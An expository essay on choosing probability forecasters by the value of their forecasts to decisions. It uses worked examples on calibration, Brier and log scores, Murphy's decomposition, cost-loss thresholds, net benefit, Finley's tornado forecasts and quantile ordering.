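# Choosing predictors by decision value rather than calibration

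## Calibration, accuracy and usefulness are different things

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that states how likely an event is, such as rain tomorrow, a loan default or a patient's return to hospital. A *predictor* is anything that produces such forecasts, whether a person, a statistical formula or an AI model. The *outcome* is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not.

The choice between predictors depends on what people mean by a good one. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated three meanings for weather forecasts. Consistency is the match between what forecasters believe and what they state. Quality is the match between the forecasts and what happens. Value is the benefit people get from using the forecasts. Quality and value can easily differ. The forecast verification guide of CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives the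 example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but little value. The guide also describes a model that puts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots, which does badly on most standard measures but may still be very useful to the person preparing the public forecast.

### Calibration and resolution

Calibration is the best-known part of a predictor's quality. A predictor is *calibrated* if, for every probability p it uses, the outcome occurs in a fraction p of the cases given that probability. For example, if a calibrated predictor gives a 60% chance of rain on certain days, it rains on 60% of them.

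In an invented record of 100 days, rain fell on 30. One forecaster, the alarmist, gave an 80% chance of rain on 40 of the days, and it rained on 24 of them, or 60%. She gave a 20% chance on the other 60 days, and it rained on 6 of them, or 10%. She is not calibrated, because she overstates the chance of rain at both levels. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between each probability a predictor states and how often the event happens when it states that probability, weighted by how often it does so. Her ECE is 0.4 × |0.8 − 0.6| + 0.6 × |0.2 − 0.1| = 0.14. A perfectly calibrated predictor has an ECE of zero.

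ECE, the usual measure of calibration in machine learning, can change sharply when the forecasts barely change. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give an example with two equally common cases, one in which the event never happens and one in which it always does. A predictor that says 50% for both is perfectly calibrated. If it instead says 49.9% for the first and 50.1% for the second, its ECE jumps from 0 to 0.499. Many predictors also rarely repeat a value exactly, so analysts group the forecasts into bins and compare the average forecast with the observed frequency in each bin. The result then depends on the choice of bins. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, calls this estimate biased and inconsistent, meaning that it need not approach the true value even with unlimited data. A small difference in reported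 ECE is therefore weak evidence that one model is better calibrated than another.

Even if ECE were easy to measure, a perfectly calibrated forecaster could still be useless. Suppose a second forecaster ignores the sky and says 30% every day, because 30% is the *base rate*, the overall frequency of rain. He is perfectly calibrated, since it rains on 30% of the days when he says 30%, but his forecasts give no information about which days will be wet. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, describe such a forecaster as well calibrated but "clearly useless" to anyone who already knows the base rate.

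He lacks *resolution*, the extent to which a predictor separates cases with different true frequencies. The alarmist has some, because rain is six times as frequent on her 80% days as on her 20% days. A predictor can have resolution even if its stated numbers are wrong. Someone who said 0% before every wet day and 100% before every dry day would have perfect resolution and the worst possible calibration, and a listener who knew this could reverse the forecasts.

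### Proper scoring rules

A *scoring rule* summarizes the quality of a set of forecasts in one number by comparing each forecast with its outcome. The most common is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of an 80% chance of rain scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

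The Brier score belongs to a class with a valuable property. A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability q and reports r. The expected scores under the Brier rule and under absolute error (the plain distance between forecast and outcome) are:

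Brier: q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

Absolute error: q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r = q + (1 − 2q)r

In the first line, the report r appears only in (r − q)², which is smallest only when r = q, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The second line is linear in r, so the forecaster does best by reporting 0 if q is below one half and 1 if it is above. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 30% expects an absolute error of 0.42 from reporting 30% and 0.30 from reporting 0.

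The other standard strictly proper rule is the *log score*, minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 80% scores 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it does not. In practice, the log score differs from the Brier score mainly at the extremes. A forecaster who gives probability zero to an event that then occurs gets a Brier score of 1 for that case but an infinite log score. Some papers treat scores as rewards and reverse the sign so that higher is better, including *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004).

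Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, argue that propriety matters just as much when forecasts come from a formula as when they come from people who might shade them. Under an improper score, a distorted forecast can rank above the forecast q even when the outcomes follow q, and an evaluator who trusts the ranking will pick the wrong predictor.

*Accuracy* in the everyday sense, the share of yes-or-no calls that turn out right, is cruder than either score because it ignores how confident each call was. *Hindcast* (2026) tested language models by replaying past prediction markets. When given retrieved evidence, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 91 markets wrong that it had called correctly without the evidence, and corrected only 64 of its earlier errors. Its Brier score still improved, from 0.250 to 0.230, because it was less confident in its wrong calls. Neither score is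 impressive, since saying 50% every time earns exactly 0.25. The study attributes the improvement to calibration. That may be right, but a total Brier score cannot show it because it combines calibration with resolution.

### Murphy's decomposition

Murphy had separated the two long before, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Sort the cases by forecast. Let w be the share of cases that receive forecast p, let q be the frequency of the event among them, and let b be the base rate over all cases. Then

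Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

where

- reliability is the sum of w(p − q)² over the different forecasts,
- resolution is the sum of w(q − b)², and
- uncertainty is b(1 − b).

The first name is misleading, because a low reliability term is the good result. It is zero for a calibrated predictor.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the derivation line by line, using the same algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper. Within a group of cases with the same forecast p and an observed frequency q, the average score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The average of the first part over the groups is the reliability term. The average of the second part is b(1 − b) minus the variance of the group frequencies around the base rate b, and that variance is the resolution term.

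The alarmist's reliability term is 0.4 × 0.2² + 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.022, her resolution is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.060, and uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.210. The decomposition therefore gives her a Brier score of 0.022 − 0.060 + 0.210 = 0.172. Scoring the 100 days one at a time gives the same result, (24 × 0.04 + 16 × 0.64 + 6 × 0.64 + 54 × 0.04) / 100 = 0.172. The base-rate forecaster has zero for both reliability and resolution, so he scores 0.210, which is worse than the alarmist's score even though he is better calibrated.

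Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains the terms in a way that is easier to remember, using *recalibration*. Recalibrating the alarmist's forecasts means replacing each one with the frequency observed when she made it, so 80% becomes 60% and 20% becomes 10%. This lowers her score from 0.172 to 0.150, and the reliability term is the size of that reduction. Resolution is the difference between the base rate's score and the recalibrated score (0.210 − 0.150). The weather scientists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. Siegert also notes that if an analyst bins forecasts that vary continuously, Murphy's three terms no longer add up exactly to the original score.

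Scores other than squared error can be split in a similar way. DeGroot and Fienberg proved that every strictly proper score for yes-or-no events splits into one part for calibration and another for how informative the forecasts are. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) establishes the result for proper scores more generally.

The uncertainty term depends only on the questions, and it can dominate the total. If an event has a base rate of 2%, a forecaster who says 2% every time scores 0.0196, which looks far better than the alarmist's 0.172 but reflects no knowledge of any individual case. This problem also affects tests of AI models. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tested language models on 3,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without retrieval or market context. It uses Murphy's terms alongside the raw scores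 because a low score alone does not establish how much a model has extracted from a question, and a difference in score between two categories of event may not reflect a difference in calibration.

### What calibration guarantees

The base-rate forecaster can be perfectly calibrated, so explaining what calibration is good for requires describing the person who uses the forecast. A *decision problem* is a set of actions with a payoff for each action under each outcome. In Gopalan and Hu's example, the payoff is −0.1 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day and −0.9 for going without one in the rain. The *best response* to a forecast is the action with the highest expected payoff for someone who takes the forecast as true. If the forecast is a 30% chance of rain, the expected payoff is 0.7 × (−0.1) = −0.07 for carrying the umbrella and 0.3 × (−0.9) = −0.27 for leaving it at home, so the best response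 is to carry it. The same is true for any forecast above 10%.

Gopalan and Hu prove that if a predictor is perfectly calibrated, then in every decision problem a person who sees only the forecast can do no better, on average, than to choose the best response to it.

The proof takes a few lines. Collect all the cases with the same forecast v. The person cannot tell them apart, so any rule for acting on the forecast leads to the same action, a, in all of them. (Choosing at random between actions does not help, since it only averages their payoffs.) Because the predictor is calibrated, the event occurs in a fraction v of these cases, and the average payoff of a is

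v × (payoff of a if the event occurs) + (1 − v) × (payoff of a if it does not).

The best response maximises this quantity, so no other rule can do better within the group. Since this holds for every value of v, no other rule can do better overall.

Simeone derives a second benefit of calibration from the same argument. With a calibrated forecast, a person can correctly compute in advance the average payoff they will get.

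Conversely, if the best response is optimal in every decision problem, the predictor must be calibrated. Gopalan and Hu show that when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a person who takes a miscalibrated forecast at face value loses, on average, at most twice the ECE compared with the best possible use of the same forecast.

The guarantee applies to "a person who sees only the forecast", which limits it in two ways. First, the person may know more than the forecast conveys. If a calibrated predictor gives a 5% chance of rain but the sky is black, the umbrella's owner should probably take it, although the best response to 5% alone is to leave it behind. In a 2024 post on a statistics blog, Jessica Hullman gives the example of a doctor who has talked to the patient and noticed things the model was not given. With such extra information ruled out, she writes, the sufficiency of calibration "can seem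 to border on tautological". That describes the proof fairly, but a guarantee that covers every decision problem at once is still worth having. Knowing that someone belongs to a group can also be extra information. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease predictor that is well calibrated over the whole population but poorly calibrated for the few patients with a certain medical history. A doctor who knows that a patient has that history has no reason to take the prediction at face value.

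The other limit is that the guarantee only compares ways of using the same predictor, and another predictor may carry more information. The guarantee holds fully for the base-rate forecaster. Someone who hears only "30%" can do no better than to act on 30%, but they may still do much worse than someone whose forecast changes from day to day.

### When the measures disagree

Two people must each choose between the alarmist and the base-rate forecaster, and will take the forecasts at face value. The first is a host who decides each day whether to hold a party indoors or outdoors, and either mistake brings a loss of 1. The second decides each day whether to hire a marquee. Hiring one on a dry day brings a loss of 7, and not having one on a wet day brings a loss of 3.

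A host who follows the base-rate forecaster always stays outdoors and is wrong on the 30 wet days. A host who follows the alarmist moves indoors on the days with an 80% forecast and is wrong on 22 days. For the decision to hire a marquee, however, the base-rate forecaster is more useful. A client who trusts the alarmist's 80% forecast should hire, but it rains on only 60% of those days, and at 60% hiring is a mistake. The alarmist's client loses 7 on each of 16 dry days and 3 on each of 6 wet days, a total of 130. The base-rate forecaster's client never hires and loses 3 on each of 30 wet days, a total of 90.

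| Lower is better | Alarmist | Base-rate forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.14 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.172 | 0.210 |
| Average daily loss, party | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Average daily loss, marquee | 1.30 | 0.90 |

Choosing by Brier score gives one person the better adviser and the other the worse one, while choosing by calibration does the reverse. The same conflict can arise among AI forecasters. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which evaluates language models on prediction markets, constructs one example in which the forecaster with the smaller ECE but a much worse Brier score leads to better decisions for someone who cares about risk, and another in which forecasts with a worse Brier score earn higher market returns. These constructed examples show that such conflicts are possible, but not how often they occur among real predictors. Someone who has to rely on one predictor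 still needs a way to choose when calibration, score and usefulness favor different ones.

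## Stating the decision and the cost of each error

The party host and the marquee client needed different forecasters only because they stood to lose different amounts from mistakes. Anyone choosing a predictor therefore has to set out the decision problem first.

### The cost-loss problem

Much of the work on the value of forecasts uses a decision with two actions, called the *cost-loss problem*. For example, a fruit grower can protect her crop against frost tonight, which costs C whether or not frost comes, or leave it unprotected, which costs L if frost comes and nothing if it doesn't. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) credits the problem to a 1922 paper by Angstrom.

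If the probability of frost is p, protecting the crop costs C, and leaving it alone costs pL on average. Protection is worthwhile when pL is at least C, which means when

p ≥ C/L.

The ratio C/L is the *threshold*. If protection costs 1 and a lost crop costs 10, the grower should protect the crop whenever the forecast probability of frost is 10% or more. The threshold does not depend on the base rate. A grower in a mild valley will rarely see a forecast as high as 10%, but when she does, she should act on it just as a grower in a frosty valley would.

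Compared with the right action, failing to protect on a frosty night costs a grower L − C rather than L, because she would have paid C even with perfect foresight. Protecting on a mild night costs her C. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* interprets medical thresholds the same way. If a patient would accept treatment once the risk of disease reaches 5%, leaving the disease untreated must be 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

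The same reasoning covers any decision with two actions and two outcomes. Let f be the cost of a false alarm and m the cost of a miss, each measured against the right action. If the event has probability p, acting is worthwhile when pm is at least (1 − p)f, so the threshold for p is f/(f + m). For the marquee client the threshold is 7/(7 + 3), or 70%, so hiring at a true frequency of 60% was a mistake.

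Often nobody can put figures on these costs. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, which compares ways of positioning patients for breast irradiation, calls this common in medical decisions. It is usually easier to state the threshold, which is the lowest probability at which a doctor or patient would act. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage*, a 2026 study of bleeding after tonsil surgery, tests its model at thresholds of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% because these are above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8–3.5% and below the point where doing nothing would be unreasonable. The first reason is weak as it stands, because the bleeding rate does not measure the cost of either error. If closer observation is little enough burden, it is worth giving to every patient. The reason is stronger as an inference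 from current practice, since hospitals that do not give every patient extra care presumably think it is not worth giving at a 3% risk.

### Two predictors and two thresholds

Two invented predictors, A and B, each give a probability for the same 1,000 cases. The event occurs in 100 of them.

| Predictor | Stated probability | Cases | Events | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 800 | 40 | 5% |
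| A | 30% | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| B | 2% | 600 | 4 | 0.7% |
| B | 40% | 400 | 96 | 24% |

A is perfectly calibrated, while B has an expected calibration error of 0.072. A also has the better Brier score, 0.080 against 0.087. Someone who looked only at these two measures would choose A.

Suppose protection costs 1 and an unprotected event costs 10, so the threshold is 10%. A client who follows A protects the 200 cases with a 30% forecast, at a cost of 200, and loses 10 on each of the 40 events among the rest, for a total of 600. A client who follows B protects 400 cases and suffers only 4 unprotected events, for a total of 440, which makes B much the better choice here.

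B's calibration errors do no harm at this threshold because they never change the action. B predicts 40% where it should predict 24%, both above the 10% threshold, and 2% where it should predict 0.7%, both below it. B also separates the cases better for this purpose, with 4 events in its low group compared with 40 in A's.

Now let protection cost 3.5, which raises the threshold to 35%. A never gives a probability that high, so its client never protects and loses 10 on each of 100 events, or 1,000. B's client still protects 400 cases, for 1,400, and loses 40 on the other events, for a total of 1,440. This time B's error matters, because 40% and 24% lie on opposite sides of the threshold. The client spends 1,400 to prevent losses of 960. (Someone who knew that B's 40% means 24% would leave those cases alone and pay 1,000.)

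These sums assume that the client can decide each case separately. Flores and colleagues distinguish such decisions from those with a fixed quota, such as the allocation of intensive-care beds. A quota can change the ranking again. If protection costs 1 but the client can protect only 200 cases, A's client protects the top 200, which contain 60 events. B gives the same forecast to 400 cases, so its client has to choose 200 of them at random, and these contain 48 events on average. A's client then pays 600, and B's client pays 720 on average. The statement of the decision should therefore include any limit on capacity as well as the costs.

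### Finley's tornadoes

The argument over how to count errors of unequal cost goes back to 1884, when Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in tornado forecasting. From March to May he had forecast, for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, whether conditions favored tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled Finley's monthly figures and corrected one apparent error in the original table:

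| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

*Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) gives the same counts. Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Critics noticed almost at once that this was less impressive than it looked. A letter to *Science* that August, signed "G.", remarked that "an ignoramus in tornado studies" could forecast no tornadoes all season and be right 95% of the time. In September G. K. Gilbert calculated that this strategy would have been right in 98.2% of Finley's own cases.

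The philosopher and logician C. S. Peirce replied in November, also in *Science*. Most of his short paper proposed a measure of skill, the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast minus the share of tornado-free cases in which he gave a false alarm. For Finley this is 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523, while someone who never forecasts a tornado scores zero. Peirce also gave a formula for the average profit from a set of forecasts:

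average profit = (profit × correct warnings − loss × false alarms) / number of forecasts.

Here the profit is the gain from a correct warning, and the loss is the cost of a false alarm. Murphy thinks this was quite possibly the first mathematical treatment of the economic value of weather forecasts.

With Finley's counts, the average profit is positive if a correct warning gains more than 72/28, or about 2.6, times what a false alarm costs, which is a low requirement for a tornado warning. Warning every district every time would do better than following Finley's forecasts only if a correct warning gained more than 2,680/23, or about 117, times the cost of a false alarm. His forecasts were therefore worth following for anyone whose probability threshold for warning lay between 0.9% and 28%. Tornadoes followed 23 of his 2,703 forecasts of no tornado (0.9%) and 28 of his 100 forecasts of a tornado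 (28%).

Never forecasting a tornado is the better choice for someone who regards a missed tornado as no worse than a false alarm. That person's threshold is 50%, and a 28% chance is below it. Flores and colleagues show that, in general, ranking predictors by accuracy is the same as ranking them by cost with C/L set at one half. They note that in prostate cancer screening, this ratio would treat erectile dysfunction from unnecessary treatment as half as bad as death. Accuracy was still the most common measure in the papers on yes-or-no classifiers they reviewed from two large 2024 machine-learning conferences, ICML and FAccT.

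### Net benefit and relative economic value

Medical researchers now use a version of Peirce's formula called *net benefit*. Dividing his average profit by the profit from one correct warning leaves

net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × t/(1 − t),

where N is the number of cases and t is the threshold. A true positive is a case in which someone acts and the event occurs, and a false positive is one in which someone acts and it does not. The weight t/(1 − t) comes straight from the cost-loss problem. A false positive costs C and a true positive saves L − C, and C/(L − C) equals t/(1 − t) when t = C/L.

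At the 10% threshold, each false positive has a weight of 1/9, so nine false alarms offset the benefit of one correct action. Per 1,000 cases, A has 60 true positives and 140 false positives, so its net benefit is 0.060 − 0.140/9 = 0.044. B has 96 and 304, which gives 0.096 − 0.304/9 = 0.062. The difference of 0.018 is equivalent to protecting about 18 more events per 1,000 cases with no extra false alarms. Each additional protected event is worth L − C = 9, which accounts for the 160 difference between the two clients' costs.

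*Tailored Bayes* explains why one number is enough to describe the decision. Treating or not treating has four possible results, and in principle a doctor would have to value all four. But if the comparison is always with treating nobody, the doctor needs to value only the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and the harm of treating someone who does not. Dividing both by the benefit leaves only the ratio of harm to benefit, which the threshold fixes. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) write that the threshold axis on a graph of net benefit would be easier to understand if it were labelled "preference".

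Net benefit is zero for someone who never acts, and its maximum is the base rate, which here is 0.1. A positive net benefit is not enough to recommend a predictor, because always acting may do better. At a 5% threshold in the same 1,000 cases, protecting everyone has a net benefit of 0.1 − 0.9 × (0.05/0.95) = 0.053. A predictor with a net benefit of 0.04 at that threshold would be better than never acting but worse than protecting everyone.

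*Relative economic value*, the usual measure in weather forecasting, builds in this comparison. It is

(cost of the best fixed action − cost with the predictor) / (cost of the best fixed action − cost with perfect forecasts).

The best fixed action is either always protecting or never protecting, whichever costs less. *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* uses a close medical counterpart called relative utility, in which the default is never to act when the threshold is above the base rate and always to act when it is below. A value of 1 means the predictor is as useful as perfect foresight, 0 means it adds nothing to knowing the base rate, and a negative value means the client would do better to ignore it.

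| | A | B | Never protect | Always protect | Perfect forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1, L = 10: total cost | 600 | 440 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Net benefit | 0.044 | 0.062 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Relative economic value | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C = 3.5, L = 10: total cost | 1,000 | 1,440 | 1,000 | 3,500 | 350 |
| Net benefit | 0 | −0.068 | 0 | −0.385 | 0.100 |
| Relative economic value | 0 | −0.68 | 0 | −3.85 | 1 |

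Total cost, net benefit and relative economic value always rank predictors in the same order for a single decision on the same cases, because each is a rescaling of the others. At the higher threshold, A ranks first, but only because its client does no worse than someone with no forecast.

Peirce's two proposals are connected, because relative economic value equals his measure of skill when the threshold equals the base rate, as it does in the upper half of the table. For A, both are 60/100 − 140/900 = 0.44. Finley's 0.523 is therefore also the relative economic value of his forecasts to someone with a threshold of 51/2,803, or 1.8%.

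These figures are all calculated for a client who knows how good the forecasts are and responds to them correctly. *What is the true value of forecasts?* (2009) instead models a client who learns from experience whether to trust the forecasts. This client gets less relative value, and the shortfall is greatest when forecast skill and C/L are both intermediate. The result comes from a psychological model, not a study of real clients, but it is a reason to treat a calculated relative value as closer to an upper limit than to an estimate.

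### A lower threshold, not a higher probability

In the cost-loss problem, the decision threshold already accounts for how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is much worse, raising the forecast probability to be safe is a mistake because it counts the difference twice.

Suppose A's forecaster worries about misses and adds ten percentage points to every forecast, so that 5% becomes 15% and 30% becomes 40%. The client with the 10% threshold now protects all 1,000 cases and pays 1,000 instead of 600. The client with the 35% threshold now protects the 200 cases in the upper group, which costs 700, and still loses 400 on the others, so her total rises from 1,000 to 1,100. The change makes both clients worse off, and a proper scoring rule would penalise it too.

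In an 1890 paper that Murphy quotes at length, Nichols argued that the more important the event, the smaller the probability needed to justify forecasting it. A probability too low for an ordinary weather prediction might therefore be high enough for a tornado warning. Nichols added that forecasters should, as far as possible, make the uncertainty of such warnings plain. In modern terms, they should use a lower probability threshold for tornado warnings and still report the probability honestly.

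Unlike a probability forecast, a yes-or-no warning already combines a probability with a threshold. Finley issued 100 tornado forecasts for 51 tornadoes. Ebert and Milne cite Murphy's observation that forecasts of rare and severe events usually outnumber the events, because people regard misses as more serious than false alarms. Issuing extra warnings is sensible when misses do more harm, so the excess isn't evidence that the forecaster's underlying probabilities are too high. The client who follows A at the 10% threshold protects twice as many cases as there are events, even though A's forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

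### When only one number is allowed

For a yes-or-no event, a single probability fully describes the forecaster's uncertainty, and each client can apply their own threshold to it. A quantity such as tomorrow's demand for bread needs a whole distribution, with a probability for every possible amount. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) thinks forecasts should ideally take that form, but he accepts that many situations call for a single number, such as when someone has to place an order. When the costs of ordering too much and too little differ, the best number to give is usually not the average.

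A shop buys loaves for 1, sells them for 4 and throws away any left over. Demand is equally likely to be 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 loaves. Each loaf is a separate cost-loss problem. Stocking it costs 1, and not having it when a customer wants it forgoes 4, so it is worth stocking if the chance of selling it is at least 1/4. The 80th loaf sells if demand is 80 or more, which has a 30% chance. The 81st sells only if demand is 90 or 100, which has a 20% chance. The shop should therefore order 80 loaves, although average demand is 55.

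The general rule follows from the same step. Let each unit left over cost o and each unit short cost u. At an order of x, one more unit saves u if demand is above x and wastes o if it is not. Ordering more pays as long as

u × P(demand > x) > o × P(demand ≤ x),

which is the same as P(demand ≤ x) < u/(u + o). The best order is the point at which that probability reaches u/(u + o). Statisticians call this point a *quantile*: the 0.75 quantile, for example, is the value that demand stays at or below with a probability of 75%. The shop loses 3 in profit on each missed sale and 1 on each unsold loaf, so u/(u + o) is 3/4, and demand first reaches that probability at 80. Ordering 80 loaves leads to an average loss from these errors of 37 a day, compared with 50 for ordering the average of 55.

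Gneiting traces the result to 1960s textbooks by Raiffa and Schlaifer and by Ferguson. If the two errors cost the same, the rule gives the median, the value that demand is equally likely to be above or below. The result assumes that the cost of an error rises in proportion to its size. *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018), a study of call centers, also considers costs that rise with the square of the error. The best forecast is then the mean if errors in both directions cost the same, and a quantity called the *expectile* if they do not.

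*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) applies the rule beyond shops to people who choose how much protection to buy, such as a grid operator deciding how much reserve power to hold against a shortfall in wind or solar output. The best amount is the quantile at 1 − C/L. This follows from applying the threshold rule to each unit of protection, since another unit is worth buying as long as the chance of needing it is at least C/L. Engineers can also build the costs of errors into a model's training. *Dynamic Local Regret for Non-convex Online Forecasting* (2019) trains a model of electricity demand on *quantile loss*, which penalizes forecasts that are too high and too low at different rates.

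None of this changes what the shop should believe about demand. Its order of 80 is higher than demand on seven days out of ten, so anyone who mistook it for an estimate of average demand would think the shop badly biased. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) avoids this confusion by using "forecast" only for the full distribution and treating any single number as a decision based on it.

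Problems arise when the person requesting a forecast and the person supplying it assume different penalties for error. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. A statistician who knew the true process forecast the mean each day. A pessimist who always forecast 0.05 had a lower average absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97. An optimist who always forecast 5 had the lowest relative error, which divides each error by the forecast. The statistician did worse than the pessimist on absolute error because the median minimizes expected absolute error, and this asset's median was less than half its mean. When she knew the scoring method in advance and could choose her forecast to suit it, her absolute error fell to 0.86. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance how their errors will be scored, or asking them for a specific quantity such as the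 mean or the 0.75 quantile.

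## Choosing a score when the decisions are not yet known

A fruit grower who knows her costs can calculate her threshold, but a weather service that sells one forecast to thousands of clients can't, nor can a company that has to pick an AI model before its staff have found uses for it. The service and the company need a score that reflects performance across many decisions. Every proper scoring rule provides one, but different rules give the most weight to different decisions.

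### Proper scores as averages over thresholds

Suppose a user with threshold t acts whenever the forecast is at least t. We scale her losses to t for a false alarm and 1 − t for a miss, which makes t the right threshold because t/(t + 1 − t) = t. Suppose also that there is one such user at every threshold between 0 and 1, all acting on the same forecast r.

If the event happens, the users with thresholds above r lose, because they did not act. If it does not happen, the users with thresholds below r lose, because they acted for nothing. If the users at threshold t have weight w(t), the total loss is

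event: ∫ᵣ¹ (1 − t) w(t) dt

no event: ∫₀ʳ t w(t) dt

Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event has this integral form if a perfect forecast scores zero. The weights are never negative, and the score is strictly proper if they are positive at almost every threshold. Flores and colleagues trace the integral to a 1966 paper by Shuford and others, and credit Schervish with recognizing that it runs over two-action decisions with different losses. A score can also have all its weight at a single threshold, as accuracy does at one half.

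Any such average is proper. Suppose a forecaster believes q but reports a higher number, r. Only users with thresholds between q and r change their action, and they now act when they should not. For a user with threshold t, the expected loss is (1 − q)t from acting and q(1 − t) from not acting, so the misreport raises it by t − q, which is never negative. The same argument works for a report that is too low. If every threshold has some weight, every misreport raises the expected average loss.

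With equal weights, w(t) = 1, the two integrals are (1 − r)²/2 and r²/2. Each is half the squared error, so the Brier score is twice the average loss of users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

With w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), they become

event: ∫ᵣ¹ dt/t = −ln r

no event: ∫₀ʳ dt/(1 − t) = −ln(1 − r)

which is the log score. Its weight is 4 at a threshold of 50% and 101 at a threshold of 1%. Thresholds from 1% to 10% together get more than half as much weight as all those from 10% to 90%. Under the Brier score they get about a ninth as much.

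### A user whose thresholds are all below 10%

Someone who takes cheap precautions against serious harm may never face a threshold above 10%. Nine tenths of the weight in the Brier score then goes to decisions that she will never make. Predictors A and B from the previous section show the effect. A had the better Brier score, but B was much more useful at a threshold of 10%. Splitting the integral at 10% shows where A's advantage comes from:

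| Lower is better | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score from thresholds below 10% | 0.0070 | 0.0039 |
| Brier score from thresholds above 10% | 0.0730 | 0.0834 |
| Brier score, total | 0.0800 | 0.0873 |
| Log score | 0.281 | 0.271 |

B is better over the range of thresholds this user cares about, but A is better in total because its lead at higher thresholds is larger. B has the better log score. In other cases, the log score may not favor the predictor that is better for the user, because it gives thresholds above 90% as much weight as those below 10%.

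In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Hoessly (2026) discusses an event with a true probability of 10%. A forecast of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.1, and a forecast of 25% has a worse score of 0.1125. Hoessly remarks that people might still think 25% is the better forecast. It is better for a user whose thresholds are all below 10%. Given the 25% forecast, she acts, which is correct at all her thresholds, whereas given the 0% forecast she does nothing. If her threshold is 5%, her expected loss is 0.045 with the 25% forecast and 0.095 with the 0% forecast.

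### Where the weights should come from

Schervish's theorem allows infinitely many sets of weights. Levinstein (2017) argues in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility* that a person who values beliefs for their practical use should base the weights on the decisions she expects to face.

His example is Alice, who has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it costs her 1 if it rains and 2 if it does not. Leaving it at home costs her 4 if it rains and nothing otherwise. Measured against the right action, a needless umbrella costs 2 and a soaking costs 3, so her threshold is 2/5. Usually, though, she does not know in advance which decisions her belief about rain will serve. She can still rate the belief by the loss she expects from acting on it, and the weight at each threshold is then

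w(t) = (probability density of facing a decision with threshold t) × (average stakes of such a decision),

where the stakes are the sum of the two losses, or 5 for the umbrella. By Schervish's theorem the result is a proper score, and it is strictly proper if she leaves every threshold open. The argument assumes that Alice maximizes expected payoff, that neither her belief nor her action changes the chance of rain, and that she does not care about having the belief for its own sake.

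On this account, different questions call for different scores. If Alice will be offered a bet that pays $2 if an event happens, at a price drawn evenly from $0 to $2, the Brier score is exactly right. For the chance that a house burns down within a year, the log score fits better, because the difference between 1% and 0.01% affects how much insurance is worth buying. It is still imperfect, because nobody's decisions depend on whether the chance is one in a million or one in ten million. For rain, Levinstein suggests the *spherical score*, because choices about picnics and umbrellas mostly depend on whether rain is more likely than not. This strictly proper score gives a threshold of 50% about 2.8 times the weight of thresholds near 0 or 1.

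The weights also affect which evidence is worth collecting. Suppose Alice thinks her team has a 50% chance of having won. She can either find out who pitched, which will move her estimate to 75% or 25%, or take a one-in-five chance of learning the result. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the first option is better, with an expected score of 0.1875 against 0.2. Under the log score, where lower is also better, the second is slightly better, at about 0.55 against 0.56.

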